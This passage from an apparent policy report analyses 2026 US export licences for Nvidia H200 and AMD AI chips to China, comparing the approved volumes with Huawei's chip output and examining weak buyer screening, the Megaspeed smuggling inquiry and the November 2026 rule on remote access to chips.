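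That is the favourable case for the H200, because the second adjustment assumes larger groups of H200s than Nvidia currently sells. Industry experts told IFP that without these larger groups, running a typical large model would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s as on Blackwell chips. For training, IFP estimated that a Chinese company could match an American Blackwell cluster by spending about 50% more. These estimates predate Nvidia's release of Rubin, so they understate how far the H200 now trails Nvidia's newest chips.

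### What Huawei can make

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, came out in 2026 with about two thirds of the processing speed of its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire had seen this drop in Huawei's published plans and thought it might mean that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, was struggling to produce powerful ones in quantity.

Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank the 950's two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400 to get more working chips from each wafer.

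Memory is a tighter limit than processors. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's planned output for the year, probably uses no HBM. That would explain why its bandwidth is a third of the H200's and why Huawei sells it for prefill.

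Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It calculates that these chips will have the same total processing performance as 880,000 H100s, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same processor. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, puts Nvidia's total at roughly 25 times Huawei's.

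These comparisons use the chips' specified speeds, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, while its specifications suggest about 76%. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

In September 2026 Huawei presented an accelerated chip schedule, so it might match the H200 before its earlier target of the end of 2027, set a year before. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

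Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what this output amounts to in practice. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a November article for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened.

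The estimate for the Horinger site was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. On its *Huawei Horinger* page, Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

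By this measure, ByteDance could have used the 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for each of the largest buyers to build a site nearly as powerful as Horinger. The 10,000 or so chips it had reportedly received by August would provide about an eighth of Horinger's computing power.

### Estimates of the American lead

IFP made the best-known estimate of how H200 sales would affect America's lead. It compared only the computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026, not chips already installed. To estimate the sales, IFP assumed how much Chinese companies would spend, added as much as $15 billion in government subsidies, and calculated how many H200s the total would buy. In some of its nine scenarios, making H200s for China also reduced the supply of Blackwell chips for American customers.

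IFP found that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China. The higher figure assumes that American developers make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks. With unrestricted H200 sales, the lead would fall to 2.1 to 6.7 times if American developers used that mode, and to about 1.3 to 4 times if they did not.

Part of that fall comes from assumed smuggling rather than H200 sales. IFP assumed that China would smuggle in some Blackwell chips in the scenarios with sales, but its figure of 21 to 49 assumes no smuggling. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of the sales, though the study does not show by how much.

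McGuire started from a number of chips rather than a budget, supposing that Nvidia would export three million H200s in 2026. He compared their processing performance with that of Huawei's chips if Huawei made two million that year and four million the next. Even with these assumptions, which were generous to Huawei, the exports would have given China more computing power in one year than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, which suggests that McGuire did not underestimate Huawei's output.

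The three million H200s now look like the unrealistic part of McGuire's scenario. He imagined Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance receiving 750,000 each, ten times the cap BIS later set on Nvidia chips for the largest buyers. He also calculated that 750,000 H200s in one place would be three times as powerful as the largest data centre then operating. By November 2026, such a site would have had about two thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2.

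The largest scenarios from the Institute for Progress (IFP) also went well beyond what BIS allowed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, IFP thought China would buy more than two million chips within a year without restrictions. After BIS published its January rule, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to one million.

The other often-repeated claim, that America would have a tenfold lead without the sales, is harder to trace. It does not match IFP's range of 21 to 49. IFP uses the phrase "almost 10x" to describe how far the H200 exceeded the export limits of late 2025. More recent estimates of the lead itself come closer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 paper by Parrack for the research organisation Forethought, puts America's advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one.

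*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compared all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies could use, including what they rent abroad. It estimated that cancelling the H200 licences and firmly enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. Rhodium did not say how much of the increase came from cancelling the H200 licences. Because so few of the chips had been delivered, the other two measures probably account for most of it.

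A lead of about tenfold is therefore plausible for the computing power that each side can use, but much too low for new chips. The lead in usable computing power is smaller because Chinese companies supplement Huawei's chips with Nvidia chips that they bought before the controls, smuggled in or rented in other countries.

### The approved chips in processing power

Licence records and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output allow a more direct calculation. BIS had approved at least 272,000 Nvidia chips for China by 11 May 2026. If all of them were H200s, their combined total processing performance would be

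$$272{,}000 \times 15{,}832 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, each with the same TPP as an H200:

$$880{,}000 \times 15{,}832 \approx 13.9 \text{ billion}$$

Full delivery would therefore have added about 31% to what Huawei makes in a year. The table repeats the calculation for other quantities. The first two rows use low and high estimates of the number of H200s, based on Nvidia's revenue. The last row counts AMD's chips as MI325Xs, with a TPP of 20,800 each.

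| Chips reaching China | Total TPP (billions) | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 53,000 H200s (Nvidia's revenue at a little over $60,000 each) | 0.8 | 6% |
| 122,000 H200s (Nvidia's revenue at $27,000 each) | 1.9 | 14% |
| 272,000 H200s (lowest possible Nvidia approvals) | 4.3 | 31% |
| 579,868 H200s (highest possible Nvidia approvals) | 9.2 | 66% |
| All 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips | 15.4 to 16.9 | 111% to 122% |

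AMD's chips make up at least a third of the approvals, and each is about 30% faster than an H200. If most of the unnamed buyers' chips were also AMD's, the company's share of the approved processing power may have been half or more, though the public debate has been almost entirely about Nvidia.

The same figures show how little the trade changed the overall balance. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. Adding 122,000 H200s to Huawei's side brings the ratio down to 23, and adding 272,000 brings it to 20. With every approved Nvidia and AMD chip it would be about 12. The two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by the end of 2025 would have brought it to 8, and McGuire's three million to about 6. (This ratio compares two companies, not two countries, because Nvidia sells all over the world.)

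So the critics who warned that America's lead would collapse were describing a much larger trade than the one that took place. But the approvals were not trivial for China, and supporters who called the chip outdated were comparing it with American chips that Chinese companies could not legally buy.

### What would change the answer

The result depends most on the estimate of Chinese output. Feith's June testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. Epoch AI counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, so this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's own figure. The 122,000 H200s implied by Nvidia's revenue would add 31% to 79% to that output, and the 272,000 approved H200s would add 68% to 175%.

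The two estimates probably differ because Epoch AI includes chips that Huawei can make only with stockpiled or smuggled memory, as well as the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 if it had only Chinese-made HBM. Their total TPP would be about 1.9 billion, the same as that of the H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold. Each H200 would matter more as the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, so renewed sales in 2027 could have a larger effect than the same number of chips did in 2026.

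Other assumptions lower the share. Huawei is China's largest AI chip designer, but Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also make AI chips, and including them would raise the figure for Chinese output. Some of the H200s Nvidia sold may also still be in Hong Kong without the electricity to run them, in which case they have added no computing power yet.

Measuring memory bandwidth instead of processing speed changes the result only slightly. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production, the 272,000 approved H200s would add 34% to the bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 output, and the 122,000 sold would add 15%. By either measure, the H200 would also benefit from better software, which lets developers get more of its theoretical speed in practice.

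All these figures assume that the H200s add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them. That assumption was still reasonable in September 2026, when Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei could not make enough AI chips for its Chinese customers.

The largest uncertainty is the stock of H200s in Hong Kong that Reuters' sources described. If 600,000 are there and Beijing lets them all into the mainland, they would add about 9.5 billion in total processing performance (TPP), or 68% of Huawei's output for 2026. Some of them may be among the chips that Nvidia has already recorded as sold, so adding the two quantities could count some chips twice.

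## Whether the chips could be kept from barred users

Supporters of the sales said the January rule addressed the fear that H200s would end up with China's military. It allowed sales only to buyers whom the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted, and it limited who could rent the chips from them. Opponents doubted that anyone could enforce those limits inside China. By November 2026 there were doubts about the vetting too, and an American criminal investigation of a Singapore company had drawn attention to chips that allegedly reached China without a licence.

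BIS tries to keep controlled goods from barred users by screening buyers, checking on them after delivery and punishing violations. Before it grants a licence, it finds out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. In an end-use check after delivery, officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and are being used as the application said. BIS can fine violators or put them on the Entity List, and the Justice Department can prosecute them.

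Screening matters most for chips in China, because the other two methods work poorly there. American officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's cooperation. Even with it, they might confirm that 10,000 chips were still in their racks without learning what the chips had computed or for whom. A Chinese company with few American assets also has little to fear from an American fine, though it could lose its supply of American chips.

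### Licensed buyers with empty offices

New Matrix, a Chinese company that was 17 months old in November 2026, had permission from BIS to build H200s into AI servers. New York Times reporters visited its registered address, in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found it empty, with bare wires in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company, according to Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their report. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the park's management office had no record of the company either.

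An empty office is weak evidence, since a young company may register at one address and work at another. The ownership records are more troubling because they connect two of New Matrix's main owners to businesses linked to Wise Road, a private equity firm in China that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road's fund. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

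In September the Times had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another company approved to handle H200s. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The Times also reported that two other approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military. People familiar with the approvals said BIS had cleared about two dozen companies to buy or handle H200s, so these four are about a sixth of the total.

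These findings suggest the screening was weak, but they do not show that any barred company received an H200. They are most worrying in the case of New Matrix, because a company that assembles servers normally passes the chips on to someone else.

The January rule forbids companies on the Entity List to take part in a sale, but a buyer's links to a listed company do not put it on the list. The suspended affiliates rule would have extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but New Matrix's reported links might not have met that test. BIS could still have chosen to refuse the application. Its officials either missed the connection or decided it did not matter.

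A BIS spokesman told the Times that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Both measures deal with violations after they happen. Licensing officers are mainly responsible for screening applications, and Bloomberg reported that BIS had lost at least 15 of them between March 2024 and April 2026.

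Kessler reportedly gave orders, relayed by Stanciuc, to approve some H200 exports over other departments' objections. This may have weakened the screening further, because the State and Defense Departments are among those most likely to know about a buyer's military ties. It is unclear whether any of their objections concerned New Matrix or Maginfra.

Nvidia's spokesperson John Rizzo replied to the Times that China's armed forces would be foolish to rely on American technology, and that Beijing had strictly limited H200 imports. The military has good reason not to build a weapon around a chip that Washington can stop supplying, but less reason to avoid training a model on one, because the finished model can run on other hardware.

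### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Four of the approved buyers in the licence tables are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but the Pentagon added three only after BIS had approved their chips. The tables end on 11 May 2026. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026). Tencent was already on the list.

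| Buyer | Nvidia and AMD chips approved by 11 May | Share of all approved chips | On the list at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% | Yes |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% | No |

Companies now on the list therefore account for at least 31% of the approved chips, but Tencent, with 17%, is the only one that was clearly on the list when BIS gave its approval. Some buyers whose names are not public may also be listed.

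According to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026), the Pentagon's designation bars a company from future Defense Department contracts but does not impose formal sanctions. The June list had 188 companies, and the ban on direct contracts took effect on 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A listed company may still buy American chips if BIS licenses the sale. Baidu and BYD were still among the cleared companies in the Times' November report, so they do not seem to have lost their licences because of the listing.

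Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the Pentagon's description of them. Alibaba also threatened legal action.

BIS broke no rule by licensing chips for Tencent, but the January rule excludes military users, and the Pentagon says Tencent supports the military. The government can defend both positions because the Pentagon's list also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through civilian work, and BIS can license chips for civilian use alone. That defence holds only if American officials can tell how Tencent uses the chips.

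The Defense Department also comments on licence applications, so it had a chance to object to the sales to Alibaba before listing the company. Its advice is not public.

### Chips that reached China without a licence

Screening can only stop buyers who apply for a licence. The Justice Department says prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. In March, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment in one of these cases, which accuses three people of conspiring to divert US-assembled AI servers to China. If the total is right, the alleged smuggling could be as large as Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China, which were roughly $3.3 billion.

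The best-known investigation is of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that Commerce investigators suspected of routing Nvidia's chips to China. The official account is the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), dated 17 November. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

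The New York Times gave a different account on 9 November. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report that Commerce investigators were deep into their inquiry when it suddenly stopped late in 2025. An unnamed Commerce official told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed BIS staff that August, saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which compiles press reports and official replies, adds that Commerce reportedly paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request.

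Commerce officials denied that Kessler had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the inquiry, according to the Taiwanese report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" but did not identify which reports were wrong. In another Taiwanese report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, 吳 (2026) interpreted the statement as a denial that the inquiry had stalled. In fact, the statement confirms that the case moved to the Justice Department but does not mention Nvidia's emails or whether Commerce paused its own work. Agencies often pause their inquiries to avoid disrupting a criminal case, so a pause would not show that Nvidia had influenced anyone. Kessler's reported instruction is also evidence against such influence.

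Prosecutors had not announced any charges against Megaspeed by 1 December, and the joint statement did not give the number or value of the chips involved. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation. Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and said it had received "limited information or assistance".

In mid-November, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. 吳 cites a Financial Times report that Commerce had delayed adding it. The Treasury Department had reportedly pushed for the listing, and on 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen". Nvidia's "no sell" list applies only to Nvidia, while adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would restrict every supplier of controlled American technology.

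### Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, with immediate effect, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). News organisations had reported that he had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for the Chinese government. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Beijing denies the allegation about the executive, and the Justice Department has not said publicly whether it believes the allegation. Megaspeed said on the day of the resignation that it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously".

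The relationship matters for export controls because the licensing system depends heavily on what Nvidia tells the government. Nvidia certifies its own supply figures, passes on buyers' accounts of their customers and keeps the records that investigators need when chips go missing. If the reports are true, Nvidia's chief executive had a conflict of interest over a customer under investigation, which would be a problem even if he never acted on it. There is no public evidence that he helped Megaspeed obtain chips, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list 17 months before he resigned.

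The Times also reported that senior officials received a classified memo about the relationship before Trump visited China with Huang in May 2026. Trump said he had not heard about it then. BIS kept approving Nvidia's sales that summer, and it is not clear whether Kessler or Lutnick had seen the memo.

Nvidia has since set up an export control committee, and its existing trade compliance team will report to it, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). The committee may make it harder for an executive to overrule the compliance staff, but it will not help them see what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

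### Criticism of Lutnick's oversight

Lutnick's critics asked whether his friendship with Huang and his ties to Chinese companies had weakened his department's oversight of Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Before he joined the government, he ran Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment bank that then held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock. The holding does not show that he intervened for Nvidia, or how much he stood to gain, since such a bank may hold shares for clients or to offset other trades.

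His department's record is a better basis for criticism. BIS licensed companies that reporters could link to blacklisted firms through corporate records. The department also left Megaspeed off the Entity List for at least 17 months after inspecting it. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce may have been waiting for the prosecutors, but it has not said so publicly.

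A spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules". The joint statement credited the Megaspeed investigation partly to Lutnick's leadership and claimed that Commerce's penalties were 18 times those under Biden, without specifying the periods it compared. Trump defended Lutnick on 16 November but also said, "He might have delayed it." Public Trust Tracker lists the remark under the Megaspeed case, though exactly what Trump meant by "it" is unclear.

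### The guidance of May 2026

Chinese companies can also use American chips without bringing them to China. In 2023, American rules began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations almost anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced this with a broader worldwide requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing that May. Morrison Foerster says it has been unclear since then which of the earlier restrictions still applied.

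BIS clarified in guidance on 31 May 2026 that an exporter needs a licence if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. The requirement therefore applies to Blackwell servers sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the servers will stay there.

The guidance did not stop the same subsidiary from renting the servers from someone else. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore legally train a model on chips in another country, even if it could not legally have bought those chips.

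### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It restricts this kind of rental by controlling the chips rather than redefining rental as an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

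The threshold of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) equals about 330 Blackwell B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If a data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat than the training of advanced models. But the exemption depends on what the chips are computing, which is harder to check than their location.

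BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, whether or not the customer is Chinese. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

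The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for chip designers in some countries to convince a foundry that their product is not a restricted AI chip.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The licence requirements for data centres and the five countries take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day exemption for some shipments already on their way ends |
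| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold to obtain a licence |

The February deadline is tight because these data centres must obtain a licence within 90 days, not just apply for one. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days for licences to send chips to allied countries in early 2025. Data centres that carry on without a licence face "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

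### Why Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 15 November, it made the unusual disclosure that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It said the rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips, but did not explain why other parts of the government had written it.

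The rule came out three days after Huang resigned, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, and Wiley calls it "long-awaited", so drafting probably began much earlier.

The authorship was unusual, most likely because the White House no longer trusted Commerce to act quickly. Treasury had reportedly already pressed Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed. Bessent also had a leading role in the trade talks with China, which the rule could easily upset. No official has publicly confirmed this explanation.

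### What the rule changes for licensed sales

Before November, the US government offered Chinese companies the H200 under strict conditions, while they could rent newer chips abroad without a licence. They had little reason to accept those conditions, and refusing to sell them the H200 did little to limit their computing power. Now that large rentals also need a licence, the H200 should be worth more to them. BIS could therefore insist on stricter terms, such as the checks on smaller cloud customers that Nvidia's buyers resisted early in 2026. But refusing to sell the chip would also now limit Chinese AI developers more than before, which is what opponents of the sales want.

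Huang's argument about dependence becomes somewhat stronger if Chinese developers lose access to rented Nvidia chips. They may then turn to Huawei. Licensed H200s would give them a legal way to keep using Nvidia's software, but only if Beijing let the chips in.

Under the new rule, BIS will also consider licences case by case for foreign data centres that rent chips to companies such as Alibaba, although the January rule kept the presumption of denial for data centres that Alibaba runs abroad. If military use is the main worry, licensed rental is safer than licensed sale, because chips in a foreign-owned data centre would be easier to supervise than chips in China. American officials inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's help, and a data centre can cut off a customer far more easily than BIS can recover an H200 from China.

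Both depend on knowing who the customer is. Under the November rule, exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control their customers. BIS had the same task with New Matrix and could get advice from three other departments, but it still approved the company.
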